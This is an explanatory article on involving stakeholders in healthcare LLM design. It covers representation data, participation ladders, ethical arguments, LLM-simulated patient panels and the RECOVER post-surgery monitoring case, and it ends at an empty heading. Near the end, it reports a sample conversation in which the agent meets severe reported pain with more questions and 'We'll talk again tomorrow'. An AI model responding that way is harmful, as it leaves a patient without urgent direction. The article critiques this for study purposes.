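# Involving patients, clinicians and other stakeholders in designing language-model tools for healthcare

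## Who has a stake in these tools, and when they can be asked

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to instructions. Hospitals, companies and research groups use LLMs to answer patients' questions, rewrite radiology reports in plain language, take medical histories and draft clinicians' messages. The field is young. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*, found 96 studies of LLMs in healthcare communication, the earliest from 2023. Thirty-eight dealt with live exchanges between a model and its users, and 32 of those appeared in 2025.

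A stakeholder is anyone who uses a tool, builds it, pays for it, governs it or is affected by it, including people who never use it. Involving stakeholders means drawing on their knowledge and wishes when designing, testing and running the tool. The methods come from the social sciences and from participatory design, a tradition in computing in which future users help design the systems they will work with.

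PreA, a chatbot tested in Chinese hospitals, shows how one tool can affect many people. It prepares patients for an appointment with a specialist and writes a referral report for the specialist to read beforehand. In a randomized trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), specialists who received these reports cut their average consultation time by 28.7%. Besides the patient and the specialist, PreA can affect a relative who helps the patient answer, a nurse who has to deal with a patient alarmed by the chatbot, and an administrator who has to decide how to use the time saved. Patients further down the queue could get an earlier appointment or a more hurried one, even if they never use PreA. PreA's developers designed it with local stakeholders and partly credit that for the result, but the comparison with usual care alone cannot show how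 much the co-design contributed.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists end users, model developers and the "data workers" who label training examples and rank model outputs as stakeholders, along with indirect stakeholders, who are affected by a tool they don't operate. Its medical example is a patient whose physician uses an LLM to help take notes. *Transparency in healthcare AI* (2026) also includes insurers, trade unions, funding bodies and competing hospitals. No project can consult everyone on such a list. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that no formula determines whom to put first, and suggest looking for the people whom design decisions represent poorly and those whom the system is most likely to harm.

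### What each group knows

Patients know what an illness is like between appointments. Pomey, Flora and colleagues (2015), in *Le « Montreal model »*, call this experiential knowledge, meaning what a person learns from living with a health problem, going through the care system, and seeing the effects on daily life and family. A patient can tell a chatbot's designers that an accurate answer is frightening at two in the morning, or that it recommends something nobody working night shifts could do. Caregivers see things that the patient may not report, and often organise and argue on the patient's behalf.

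*Stakeholder Perspectives of Clinical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Hogg, Al-Zubaidy and colleagues, 2023), a review of interviews and other qualitative research, is the fullest source on the professional groups. Doctors can judge whether an output is clinically sound and whether it arrives when someone can act on it. Nurses often know how work gets done, including the parts that hierarchy hides. The review includes a study of an AI system that reads retinal photographs, in which several nurses were frustrated that physicians dismissed their assessments. Some saw the system's result as a way to prove their own readings. A team that interviewed only the physicians would probably have missed that use.

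Engineers know what a model can and cannot do, and what a requested change would take. Administrators know which other projects compete for the same staff. Hogg and colleagues describe hospitals that wrote business cases too quickly and bought systems without understanding the problem they were meant to solve. Regulators and policymakers see many sites, so they can notice what the review calls "use case creep", where practitioners gradually start using a tool in settings it was not trained or validated for. Neither industry nor clinicians felt able to take on legal responsibility, because each understood only part of the whole.

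These groups overlap, since a nurse can also be a caregiver, and they disagree with each other. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026), based on interviews with 55 stakeholders in four European countries, lists recurrent sources of tension, including differing views between IT specialists and clinicians, limited physician involvement, and uncertainty over who does what.

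### Whose views reach the research

Hogg and colleagues also counted how many of the views they found came from each type of stakeholder. They extracted 1,721 excerpts from 111 studies published between January 2014 and April 2021. Each excerpt was a continuous passage giving one stakeholder's perspective.

| Group | Excerpts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Health care professionals | 1,204 | 70% |
| Patients, carers and other members of the public | 196 | 11.4% |
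| Developers | 133 | 7.7% |
| Health care managers and leaders | 129 | 7.5% |
| Regulators and policymakers | 59 | 3.4% |

Later papers sometimes misreport these figures. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder-centric participation in large language models enhanced health systems*, attribute the 70% to physicians alone and give caregivers 7.7%, which is the developers' share. Caregivers actually accounted for six excerpts, or 0.35%. Of the 61 excerpts about patients or carers as adopters of a tool, 35 came from people who were neither.

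The count is limited to passages in journal articles. Publishing in journals rewards professionals more than patients, which Hogg and colleagues name as a likely cause of the imbalance. The count also predates the current generation of LLM tools. Most of the systems in the 111 studies followed rules written by experts, and the review excluded chatbots that deliver treatment.

No later review repeats the same exercise exactly, but several recent ones have similar findings. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* (November 2026) covers 32 studies, of which 59.4% focused on clinicians and 25% included patients directly. For LLMs specifically, *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials* (November 2026) covers 30 studies of leaflets and similar texts that a model wrote for patients; 23 of them reported how many researchers took part but reported no patient involvement.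 Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found physicians in nearly all of 37 studies, nurses in many and other professions only occasionally. That review included only studies involving clinical staff, so it can't be used to estimate the patients' share. Patients appear to be better represented in cancer research, though not in work on LLMs. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools* (2026) examines 40 studies of digital tools, none of which developed or evaluated an LLM, and found that patients and clinicians were the most involved groups, with caregivers again less involved.

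### Four phases at which to ask

A tool's development lifecycle runs from the first idea through building, testing and clinical integration (its entry into routine patient care) to later revision. Wang and colleagues divide the lifecycle into four phases and name stakeholders and methods for each.

| Phase | Stakeholders | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualization and development | Patients, clinicians, caregivers and administrators, particularly from underserved groups | Surveys and interviews before design; design workshops with an LLM as moderator; simulated scenarios; adapting the model with medical documents and examples |
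| Benchmarking, risk mitigation and evaluation | Clinicians, administrators, policymakers | Performance measures chosen with stakeholders; artificial patient data; red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe or biased answers); clinical trials |
| Clinical integration | Clinicians, patients, caregivers, administrators | Automated workflows with points where clinicians check the output; explanations of outputs; staff training; regular feedback sessions |
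| Longitudinal adaptation and refinement | All of them | Further training on people's ratings of outputs; live monitoring; short development cycles; pilot tests; surveys, interviews and focus groups |

Stakeholders can influence different things at each phase. Before development, a patient can still say that a chatbot is the wrong solution to the problem. During testing, stakeholders can decide what counts as a good result. Wang and colleagues cite a review that suggests why this matters. Of 519 studies of healthcare LLMs, 95.4% measured accuracy, while 15.8% looked at fairness, bias or toxicity. They also cite a red-teaming exercise in which models sometimes left out pain management for Black patients whose cases were identical to those of White patients. At clinical integration, staff discover burdens that testing did not reveal, such as the time a doctor spends checking a machine-written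 note. After that, people who have used the tool for months, or stopped using it, have the most to report.

The framework is an untested proposal, and Wang and colleagues call for empirical studies to validate it. One of their two illustrations is a smartwatch system that gives clinicians feedback on how they talk to patients, which had not yet been validated in real clinics. The other describes what researchers could do. The framework also omits patients and caregivers from the stakeholders it lists for the testing phase, when somebody decides whether a tool is good enough. Several of its "participatory solutions" are engineering techniques that involve nobody unless a team chooses to ask. The most doubtful part is the suggestion that LLMs could play the part of groups who are hard to recruit. A simulated caregiver may help a team rehearse its questions, but it cannot report an experience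 the team has never heard of, and using one still leaves real caregivers out of the process.

*Rural community engagement and cultural considerations in the design and deployment* (2026) reviewed research on remote health monitoring, a related technology, and found 39 studies that engaged stakeholders in some way. Of these, 33 did so during deployment and 23 during design.

### Ways of asking

Developers receive most of what people say about a tool as qualitative feedback, which consists of remarks in interviews, workshops or free-text comments that researchers sort into themes. Interviews let each person talk at length, which gives depth but takes a lot of time and covers few participants. A focus group is a guided discussion among people with something in common, who often prompt each other to describe shared experiences. *Patient- and Caregiver-Informed Considerations for the Design and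 Implementation* (2026) draws on six small-group discussions with 16 patient and caregiver advocates about generative AI. People can also hold back in a group. Rambach and colleagues describe a project that held separate sessions for physicians and nurses so that rank would not distort the answers.

In a design workshop, participants make something, such as a sketch of a screen or a ranked list of features, which forces them to choose between options. In a think-aloud session, a person voices their thoughts while using the tool to carry out a task, which exposes confusion they might forget an hour later. Surveys reach many people cheaply but cover only the questions someone thought to ask. Usage logs, the automatic records of what users did, cover everyone who used the tool and do not depend on memory or politeness. They can show that half the users left after the second message, but not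 why, and they contain nothing about people who never started.

### What feedback can change

Developers can alter an LLM tool in several places, and each suits a different kind of comment. The easiest to change is the prompt, the written instructions and context that accompany a user's question. A developer can rewrite it in an afternoon, without retraining the model, to act on comments about tone, length, reading level, or when the chatbot should send someone to a doctor. Complaints that the answers are out of date or ignore local practice are better addressed through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers from documents fetched from a vetted collection. Stakeholders can help choose those documents. *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement for the responsible integration* (Jaiswal, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes how committees that included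 patients reviewed and ranked a chatbot's source material.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, needs hundreds or thousands of consistent ratings or corrected answers. An interview can't be used as training data until somebody turns it into examples. Think-aloud sessions are the most natural source of changes to the interface, such as its buttons, warnings, languages and font size. Changes to the workflow determine who sees an output, who checks it and what happens next. Frontline staff usually spot workflow problems, but someone with authority over their time has to fix them.

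In practice, stakeholders mostly influence the parts of a tool around the model. Of the 96 studies that Chang and colleagues reviewed, 83 examined OpenAI's ChatGPT, alone or against other models, and only four used models that the researchers had developed. A hospital that rents a commercial model can change the instructions, the documents and the screen, but has little say over the original training. The pattern was similar in the 37 studies of decision-support systems that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, even though many of those teams trained their own models. Clinicians helped to identify the variables used for training in six studies, and helped to shape displays and explanations in far more. Some feedback is about whether to use a chatbot at all, as when a patient says "I want a person to tell me this." A team that first hears this after launch will find it very hard to act on.

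### How much say people get

How much influence a focus group gives its participants depends on who makes the decisions afterwards. In the classic description of this range, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) arranged examples from American federal housing and anti-poverty programmes on eight rungs, according to how much power residents had over the outcome. The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, are non-participation, in which officials set out to "educate" or "cure" the residents. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are what Arnstein calls tokenism, in which people may hear, speak and even sit on a committee while officials keep the right to decide. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give residents real power, ranging from negotiating with officials to full managerial control.

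For a hospital chatbot, informing means telling patients that it exists. Consultation means asking for their views, for example in a survey, while others keep the decision. Placation might mean giving two patients seats on an advisory board that the hospital can overrule. Partnership begins when patients can negotiate what the chatbot does, and under delegated power they would hold most of the votes on whether to release it.

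Arnstein thought consultation could be useful. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents overcharged by local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. She objected to consultation on its own. Surveys had repeatedly "documented" that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing what other options they had. Arnstein suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that prepaid health insurance was possible. Asking patients which features they would like in a chatbot carries the same risk if they aren't told that the money could pay for a nurse on the telephone. Arnstein also admitted that the ladder is a simplification, because neither officials nor residents are a single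 bloc and real programmes might need 150 rungs.

The Montreal Model, which the University of Montreal's medical faculty has developed since 2010, is similar but friendlier in tone. Pomey and colleagues describe a continuum from information to consultation, collaboration and partnership, and apply it to individual care, the organisation of services and the health system as a whole. In individual care, information means giving patients documents about their disease, consultation means asking them to judge their care, and collaboration means discussing decisions with them. In partnership, a patient with cancer attends the team meeting about their own treatment, and their contribution counts as much as anyone else's. When a hospital reorganises a service, patient partners help make decisions at every stage, from diagnosing the problem to adjusting the solution. Jaiswal and colleagues have applied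 the model to software with MARVIN, a family of chatbots first built for people living with HIV.

The two schemes differ on the purpose of participation. Arnstein starts from a conflict of interest and judges participation by who can outvote whom. Pomey and colleagues start from the idea that scientific and experiential knowledge are each incomplete without the other, and their highest level is joint decision-making, roughly Arnstein's sixth rung. Most AI projects stop well below that on either scale. *Critical conversations* (2025), an article on chatbots that take medical histories in children's intensive care, cites a 2023 assessment by Delgado and colleagues that participatory AI design is mostly "consultative", meaning that developers draw out particular preferences or values from participants. Rambach and colleagues found much the same among clinicians, who have more standing in a hospital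 than patients do. Several of the studies they reviewed involved clinicians mainly through interviews, focus groups or usability tests, with no explicit co-design.

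## The ethical case for involving stakeholders, and the objections

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) divides the reasons for involving stakeholders into instrumental and normative. Instrumental reasons are that participation makes the tool safer, more useful or more profitable. A normative reason is that including the people a tool will affect is right regardless of the results. If a hospital built one chatbot with patients and another without them, and both worked equally well, only the normative reasons for involving patients would remain. The benefits of participation are hard to measure and to attribute, as *Power to the People* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges, so it matters how much of the case would hold without them. The case rests on four arguments, about risk, knowledge, disadvantage and justification.

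### People who bear the risks should have a say

A health tool exposes patients to risks such as false reassurance or a missed emergency. Patients rarely choose the tool and often cannot avoid it. Ziems and colleagues observe that most end users have little influence over how developers design LLMs. If people who expose others to an avoidable risk owe them some influence over it, patients have a claim to a say in the tool's design.

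Andrea Downing, who carries a mutation that gave her up to an 87% chance of breast cancer, told the health-policy podcast Tradeoffs in 2024, "What scares me is decisions about us are being made without us." She co-founded the Light Collective, a patient-led nonprofit, after discovering that outsiders could infiltrate the Facebook support groups she relied on.

A sceptic will challenge the premise about influence by pointing out that nobody consults passengers about the design of aircraft brakes, because regulators and professional duties protect them. The comparison shows that the argument doesn't by itself establish that patients should take part in design, since a competent regulator might look after their interests. But it fits LLM tools less well, because engineering can't settle many of the choices in a prompt, such as how bluntly to discuss a prognosis. The argument doesn't depend on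 involvement improving the tool, but it would weaken if involvement made the tool worse, since patients also have a claim to safe care.

But participation takes time and energy, and sick people have the least to spare. Participants also face what Birhane and colleagues call an "epistemic burden", because they have to learn enough to reason about a design before they can question it. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that full participation was impossible, because people who came to the office and joined in every decision would have no time for anything else. Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man, and shorter or remote sessions do reduce the demands on participants.

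Patients still do work when they are kept out of the design. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) count as labour the stress and lost sleep of people who fit medical devices into their daily lives, and the effort of smoothing things over when a chatbot fails. People often do this work unpaid and without having agreed to it.

Sloane and colleagues conclude that organisers should treat participation as work, which means asking for consent, letting people opt out and offering pay. It is unfair to leave participants unpaid when everyone else in the meeting draws a salary. Pay also affects who comes, since people who cannot afford to miss a day's work are less likely to attend an unpaid weekday workshop. However, a patient may hesitate to criticise a hospital that pays them, especially if it also treats them. Organisers can reduce that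 pressure by paying people for their time regardless of what they say, and by promising that leaving the project will not affect anyone's care. People should decide for themselves whether they are too ill to take part. Birhane and colleagues count abstaining and refusing as forms of participation, which is a reason to invite people even when many will decline.

### Stakeholders know things that designers do not

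The argument from knowledge is purely instrumental. It depends on four assumptions: that patients, carers and staff know things that matter to the design, that designers can't easily learn these things elsewhere, that the sessions bring them out, and that somebody acts on them. The first two are easy to support. Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience*, mention the words that people prefer, reject or find distressing in neonatal intensive care units. Downing says that patients also know which outcomes matter and what harms their community may face.

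The other two assumptions often fail. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers on participatory AI projects in healthcare and other fields. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, for example the information it used or its decision threshold. Sixty-eight projects gathered people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those met their participants only once. The argument can justify only the kinds of involvement that bring knowledge into a design, and identifying those kinds requires evidence.

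Some developers doubt that lay people can contribute at all on technical matters. Researchers interviewed by Delgado and colleagues said stakeholders had no idea how the technology works, or were "bad at coming up with mental models of what they value". These doubts are justified for some tasks. A patient can't tell whether a database is returning the wrong documents, and Wang and colleagues warn that stakeholders unfamiliar with LLMs may miss a system's faults.

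But many decisions that seem technical also involve value judgements. An engineer can estimate how many needless hospital trips each setting of a chatbot's emergency warning will cause. Once somebody explains the numbers, patients can judge how many of those trips are worth accepting to catch one emergency in time. One researcher interviewed by Delgado and colleagues similarly said that people can discuss design choices if the team explains their consequences. Lay people can also help with analysis. For *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* (2023), 17 public collaborators in England discussed medical AI in focus groups, and two members of the public helped to analyse the transcripts as co-authors.

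Another objection is that involving stakeholders takes too long. At a physicians' panel in March 2024, the patient advocate Grace Cordovano heard someone say that "clinical transformation with AI is easier without patients". She told the blog Health Populi that she felt insulted on behalf of patient communities, whose members were already using AI tools and building their own. She said policy should recognise patients as "end-users and co-creators".

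The remark may still be true in the short run. People interviewed by Delgado and colleagues described company targets, research grants and academic deadlines that left little room for long relationships with participants. One said, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours." Delaying a useful tool can also hurt patients. Stanford's patient panel offers some evidence of how much delay patient review causes in practice. In principle, the time spent on review should depend on the stakes, so a tool that reformats appointment letters needs less discussion than one that answers people in a crisis.

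### Leaving out badly served groups can deepen their disadvantage

Health data already represent some people poorly, a group John Halamka, president of the Mayo Clinic Platform, calls the "algorithmically underserved". Health Populi's summary says people can be underserved because they have no electronic records, belong to a group too small for an algorithm to learn from, or have a characteristic for which the algorithm works badly. If developers build a tool from such data without involving these people, they reproduce the gap and lose a chance to notice it. These people then fall further behind if the tool improves care for everyone else.

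The last step of this argument depends on evidence. A statistical check could show that a tool misses more diagnoses among Black women even if no Black women took part in designing it. Participation adds something if it leads the team to check for a harm it had not thought of, or to fix one it would have tolerated. Excluding people whom medicine has excluded before may also be wrong in itself, but that is a normative claim and belongs with the argument about risk.

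The strongest objection is that the people who take part are usually unrepresentative. In 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues examined, the project's leaders chose the stakeholders. One interviewee admitted that starting with people who were easy to contact had left out those the project most wanted to benefit. Birhane and colleagues say that the people left out are typically the worst-off, including those with low literacy, little time or no link to the right networks. Downing, who was the only patient invited to meetings, said, "I can't represent everybody." When the Light Collective drew up a list of patients' rights concerning AI, it made sure that most of the co-authors were people of colour who represented organisations serving their communities.

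How much it matters that a panel is unrepresentative depends on what the team infers from it. Eight volunteers can't show that most patients want a feature, but even one can show that a chatbot's advice about storing insulin is useless to someone without a fridge. A design team with no patients is even less representative. The danger is that a team treats the preferences of a few articulate regulars as "the patient view" and stops seeking out other patients' views.

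Commercial growth makes this worse. Sloane and colleagues point out that consultation is specific to its context and loses value as a company sells the product elsewhere. A company that designs a chatbot with patients in one city still needs to consult patients when it sells the chatbot in another.

### Institutions must justify their tools to the people subject to them

A hospital that puts a chatbot between patients and their doctors should be able to justify it to those patients. The justification has to answer patients' actual objections, which the hospital can only guess at unless it asks. Downing argues that without patients in the discussion, developers are not accountable to the people who will suffer if something goes wrong. This argument would hold even if involving patients did not change the tool, provided that the hospital listened, gave its reasons and could have decided otherwise.

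Tokenism violates that last condition. Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing" and give the example of cities that began to require public workshops before granting building permits. Experts could hold the workshop and ignore what people said. Birhane and colleagues find an older example in British colonial Africa in the 1920s, where the administration ruled through local chiefs and used their authority to make its own power look legitimate. In AI, only eight of Delgado and colleagues' 80 projects involved stakeholders to shape the system's scope and purpose. None let stakeholders rule out AI, so a patient who joined could discuss only how to use it. This is partly because the sample included only projects that were about AI from the start.

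The objection that participation lends approval to decisions already made is true of much practice. Some researchers told Delgado and colleagues that any participation is better than none. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because a token exercise can exploit participants, strengthen those who already hold power and crowd out something better. The remedy is to tell participants beforehand which decisions are still open, and afterwards what changed and which requests the team refused. If only the wording is open, the team should call the exercise consultation. Patients can also take part to test how much influence they have. Downing knew of early initiatives that had turned patient groups away, and when a National Academy of Medicine working group later invited the Light Collective in, she treated the invitation partly as a way to find out how much the Collective could change.

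A related fear is that participation shifts responsibility to patients, because a developer whose chatbot harms someone could say that patients approved it. It is already unclear who is responsible for a tool, and Wang and colleagues report that patients worry about who would answer for an error. But responsibility should depend on control, and the developer can measure the model's error rate, pay for more testing or switch the tool off, while a patient who commented on a draft screen cannot. Patients would take on a significant share of responsibility only if they had real power over the release, as they would on the upper rungs of Arnstein's ladder.

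Participation cannot replace law. Birhane and colleagues argue that citizens of a democracy have rights and that decision-makers must answer to them, but a panel convened by a company does not have that standing.

### Why a patient's consent is a different matter

Consent to treatment and involvement in design cannot replace each other. Consent is one person's permission for their own care. Patients give it once the tool exists, and they can refuse or, usually, change their minds later. Involvement in design comes earlier and affects what everybody will be offered. Members of a patient panel have no authority to consent for other patients, and may decline to use the tool they helped design. Downing objects to predictive models that hospitals use on patients without their knowledge, and a well-run panel would not make that practice acceptable.

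A patient's agreement to the use of a tool at the clinic does not show that the tool is well designed. The patient may have agreed because the alternative was a six-week wait. Individual consent also leaves out people whom the tool affects indirectly, such as relatives.

### Language models as moderators and stand-ins

Wang and colleagues suggest that LLMs could ease several of these difficulties by taking on two roles. As a moderator, a model would support a design session between people by turning their remarks into draft screens, inventing scenarios for them to react to, asking follow-up questions and pointing out gaps. In a session on patient intake, it could break the goal of shorter waits into tasks such as registration and triage, then suggest solutions for each.

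Wang and colleagues expect a moderating model to speed up the session, relieve the human facilitator and include more people, but they offer little evidence. They cite Lu and colleagues for the claim that a structure of initiation, discussion and convergence helps people and models to generate ideas together, but that paper is about making language models more creative by having them discuss and play roles. A moderating model could still be useful. Its summaries will leave out some of what participants say, but the participants will be there to object.

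A model used as a stand-in would play the part of absent people, and Wang and colleagues hope the design would then reflect views it would otherwise miss. Similar proposals have appeared in many fields. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 papers and products that put models in place of human participants. Fourteen cited speed or scale as a reason, eight cited cost, eight cited diversity, and six cited protecting people from harm.

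The most developed version in healthcare is Panelyze, which Steele, Strachan and colleagues (2026) built to review plans for medical studies and describe in *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research*. They start from the real problem that the same available, articulate "frequent flyers" dominate patient panels. Panelyze generates a panel of fictional people whose ages, ethnic groups and occupations match census figures to within 10%. The researcher can edit each persona, including its invented history of illness. A model then writes a discussion of 3,000 to 5,000 words among the personas, led by a fictional facilitator.

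In a test, the simulated panel's criticisms of a proposed ten-year heart trial included the wages working people would lose by attending clinic visits and the lack of a patient advisory group.

Steele and colleagues present the system as preparation for a human panel, not a replacement. They say that early comparisons with real panels found substantial agreement, and that each kind of panel raised topics the other had missed. They have not yet published those comparisons, and they say the assumption that the personas are a reasonable proxy for real people still needs testing. An earlier account, HTN's *AI-simulated PPIE panels using large language models being explored* (2025), reports the hospital's statement that professional coordinators rated the simulated feedback as comparable in relevance and value to that of human panels, but the coordinators are not the people being simulated.

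Lammons and colleagues, three professionals in patient involvement and a member of the public, wrote their paper largely in response to Panelyze, and a number of public contributors signed in support. They name four risks: distorted outputs, unrepresentative training data, the displacement of patients' voices and the loss of learning. Better models might reduce the first two, but the others would remain even if the models simulated patients accurately, because involvement is also a relationship in which researchers and patients change each other's minds.

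Critics of simulating panel members with language models call it a "category error" to treat generated text as lived experience. They also argue that marginalised people are missing from panels because of problems with trust, access, power and pay, and that generating their opinions solves none of these. They fear that pressure to save money could turn simulation into "an elaborate and compelling route back to tokenism".

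The category-error objection is right that simulated answers aren't testimony, but it doesn't settle whether simulations are useful. A model can correctly predict that patients will mind losing a day's pay, even though it has never lost one. How well models predict has to be tested, and Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*. They recruited 99 people online, asked them to imagine being patients, and had them answer questions about hospital discharge summaries. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same questions while playing people of various ages, ethnic groups and levels of education.

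The models came closer to the human answers on factual questions, such as what the diagnosis was, than on how clear or difficult the text felt. On the factual questions, every model matched people with degrees better than people without them. The models also chose "I don't know" too rarely, and asking them to reason step by step did not make them give the full range of less common answers. This fits an earlier finding. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared four older models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities, and found that the models misrepresented groups and understated the differences within them.

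A simulated patient therefore seems least reliable where Wang and colleagues most want to use one. Only one participant in Ma and colleagues' human sample was 65 or over, so the study provides little evidence of how well models can imitate the older people who most often receive such summaries. Ma and colleagues recommend simulation for screening patient materials, alongside human evaluation.

Rehearsal is another reasonable use. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 people practised research interviews on simulated participants. The answers revealed gaps in their questions, and one person widened a study as a result. But nine of the 21 worried that the practice was too easy or unrealistic. Several pointed out that real interviewees can be brief, cautious or incomplete, and one said that the simulated answers "covered everything" she wanted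 to hear. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) suggests a helpful dividing line: a simulation can give evidence about a questionnaire, such as whether different groups would understand a question in the same way, before real people answer it. In an interview, what the person says is itself the finding. (Virtual patients that test a finished chatbot for errors do a different job again.)

Another weakness of Panelyze as a source of criticism is that the researcher chooses the personas' histories and can select a panel profile that adjusts the balance of sceptical and supportive responses. Steele and colleagues reasonably regard these settings as more transparent than the hidden biases of recruitment. But a real panel can be more hostile than the researcher intended and can keep objecting after the meeting. Its members can also report an unethical project to a regulator or a newspaper, which a model won't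 do. Agnew and colleagues list powers that people lose when a model replaces them, including the power to withhold their data, opt out, express discontent and resist.

A simulated patient can therefore contribute something to the argument from knowledge, and less to the argument about disadvantage. However accurate it becomes, it contributes nothing to the arguments about risk and justification, because it bears none of the tool's risks and a hospital that answers its objections has not yet justified the tool to any real person.

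Models can also help real people take part, which Lammons and colleagues support. A model can translate between languages, caption a meeting for a deaf participant or help a neurodivergent participant prepare a response. In their checklist, Lammons and colleagues ask researchers who are about to consult a model whether a person could answer the question from lived experience. If so, the researchers should put it to at least one such person.

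## Asking before anything is built, in cancer care after surgery

People who have had surgery for a gastrointestinal cancer, such as stomach, pancreatic or colon cancer, can develop sepsis or an internal leak after they go home. Hospitals can check on them by telephone, which takes up nurses' time, or by questionnaire, which patients tire of. *RECOVER* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) describes an alternative that uses an LLM. A conversational agent on a smart speaker asks the patient about symptoms every day, and clinical staff read the results on a dashboard. The team consulted patients and staff before building the full system.

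### Interviews for patients, design sessions for staff

The researchers interviewed five patients recruited through posters and online cancer support groups. The patients described their recovery, their dealings with doctors and nurses, and what they would want from an AI system that monitored them.

Five clinical staff had a much larger part. They attended seven video sessions of about half an hour each over two months, and no patients took part. Three of the staff were doctors and two were patient coordinators, a role that includes nurse practitioners and involves more contact with patients. One coordinator and one doctor came to every session, while the surgeon came to the first and the last.

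Two researchers had already drafted a chatbot using OpenAI's GPT-4, tried it on an imaginary patient and sketched a dashboard, so it is slightly generous to say that the team asked "before anything was built". Staff spent much of the sessions commenting on the draft's conversations, and the prompt went through nine major revisions. This was a good use of a doctor's half-hour, because it is easier to object to a particular sentence than to imagine a chatbot from nothing. When the draft told the imaginary patient "You are maintaining well" because of a good appetite, a coordinator pointed out that this was a clinical assessment, which the chatbot wasn't supposed to make. The other coordinator described a reply that played down a change in bowel movements as "scary, even!"

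But a draft also narrows the discussion. Before consulting anyone, the team had already decided to address poor monitoring with a chatbot and a dashboard. The interview script for patients began with open questions about recovery, then asked whether they knew of ChatGPT and what they would think of an agent like it.

### Six strategies and the features they became

Yang and colleagues condensed what they had heard into six design strategies.

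| Strategy | Need or remark behind it | Resulting feature |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the clinically critical symptoms | Patients needed guidance on what to report; staff said "stoic" patients play down serious symptoms | Twelve symptom questions and an open one, with follow-up questions whenever the patient reports a symptom |
| Make the conversation interactive and easy to understand | Three patients felt they knew too little about their surgery and recovery; staff expected some to ask what constipation is | Simple wording, with explanations on request |
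| Respond quickly, and have staff follow up | A patient said of people at a low point, "they need the doctors to be there 24/7" | An agent that replies at once, with clinical instructions from staff later |
| Direct staff to the crucial updates | A doctor wanted "a snapshot" of the day's reports | A coloured dot for each symptom, and a patient list sorted by severity |
| Filter the information for quick review | Staff wanted a short summary, and a link from each dot to the conversation | A machine-written summary above the full transcript, with the relevant passages highlighted |
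| Limit privacy, safety and ethical risks | The surgeon wanted the agent to tell patients "we're not your 911"; a coordinator worried that outside companies might misuse patients' data | A list of forbidden replies in the prompt, a version of OpenAI's service that complies with US health-privacy law, and transcripts that staff can check |

Staff and researchers disagreed most sharply about the colours. The researchers had followed the usual convention of using red, yellow and green to show how bad a symptom is. Staff rejected this and wanted the colour to show how important the symptom was, with a separate number for how bad the patient said it was. In the final version, breathlessness appears in red even if the patient rates it one out of ten, because staff had met too many patients who called serious breathlessness manageable. The researchers would probably not have arrived at this rule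 alone, and it is the clearest evidence that the sessions changed the product.

The rule also has drawbacks. If a dashboard marks every mild case of breathlessness in red, staff could learn to ignore red. Only staff ranked the symptoms, and they put low mood in the lowest category, although patients had described emotional breakdown in their interviews.

Staff also shortened the conversation. They found an early list of questions "unwieldy" and considered dividing it into thirds before settling on a narrower set. Three of them agreed that the agent should skip anything the patient had already answered. This was hard to build because the agent often took "I'm feeling great" as an answer to every question and skipped the rest. Consultation couldn't have revealed this fault before there was an agent to run, and the researchers noticed it while revising the prompt. They then made the model mark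 every question as "not discussed", "in discussion" or "discussed" before each reply.

### Patients wanted answers and staff wanted information

Three of the five patients imagined an agent that would answer all sorts of questions and offer solutions to their symptoms. One of them described "something like a doctor". The staff wanted it to collect information and avoid anything resembling a medical judgement.

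Yang and colleagues resolved this by having the agent respond immediately and staff give clinical instructions later. Under the final prompt, the agent must be friendly and empathetic, but it must not hint at a diagnosis, give health advice or arrange an appointment. If a patient wants any of these, it can suggest contacting the clinical team. All the staff thought the agent should acknowledge discomfort, but they disagreed about the empathy. Yang and colleagues kept the sympathy, although one participant said that hearing a bot say sorry "makes me kind of cringe".

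On the main point in dispute, the design followed the staff's wishes. Patients got a fast response, but it was mostly further questions. In a sample conversation in the preprint by Yang and colleagues, the user reports a sharp stomach pain that started about 12 hours earlier, rates it eight out of ten and is unable to eat because of it. The agent asks its remaining questions, thanks the user and ends with "We'll talk again tomorrow." It never suggests calling anyone, and it doesn't give the surgeon's warning about 911. The dashboard would show a red dot, but someone would have to be looking at it to notice.

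The staff had good reason to be cautious, since false reassurance could delay treatment for a leak. But the tool could respond to symptoms without diagnosing the patient. For example, surgeons could approve a fixed message telling patients with certain symptoms to phone the hospital at once. A patient in the design sessions might well have asked for such a message.

### What the pilot turned up

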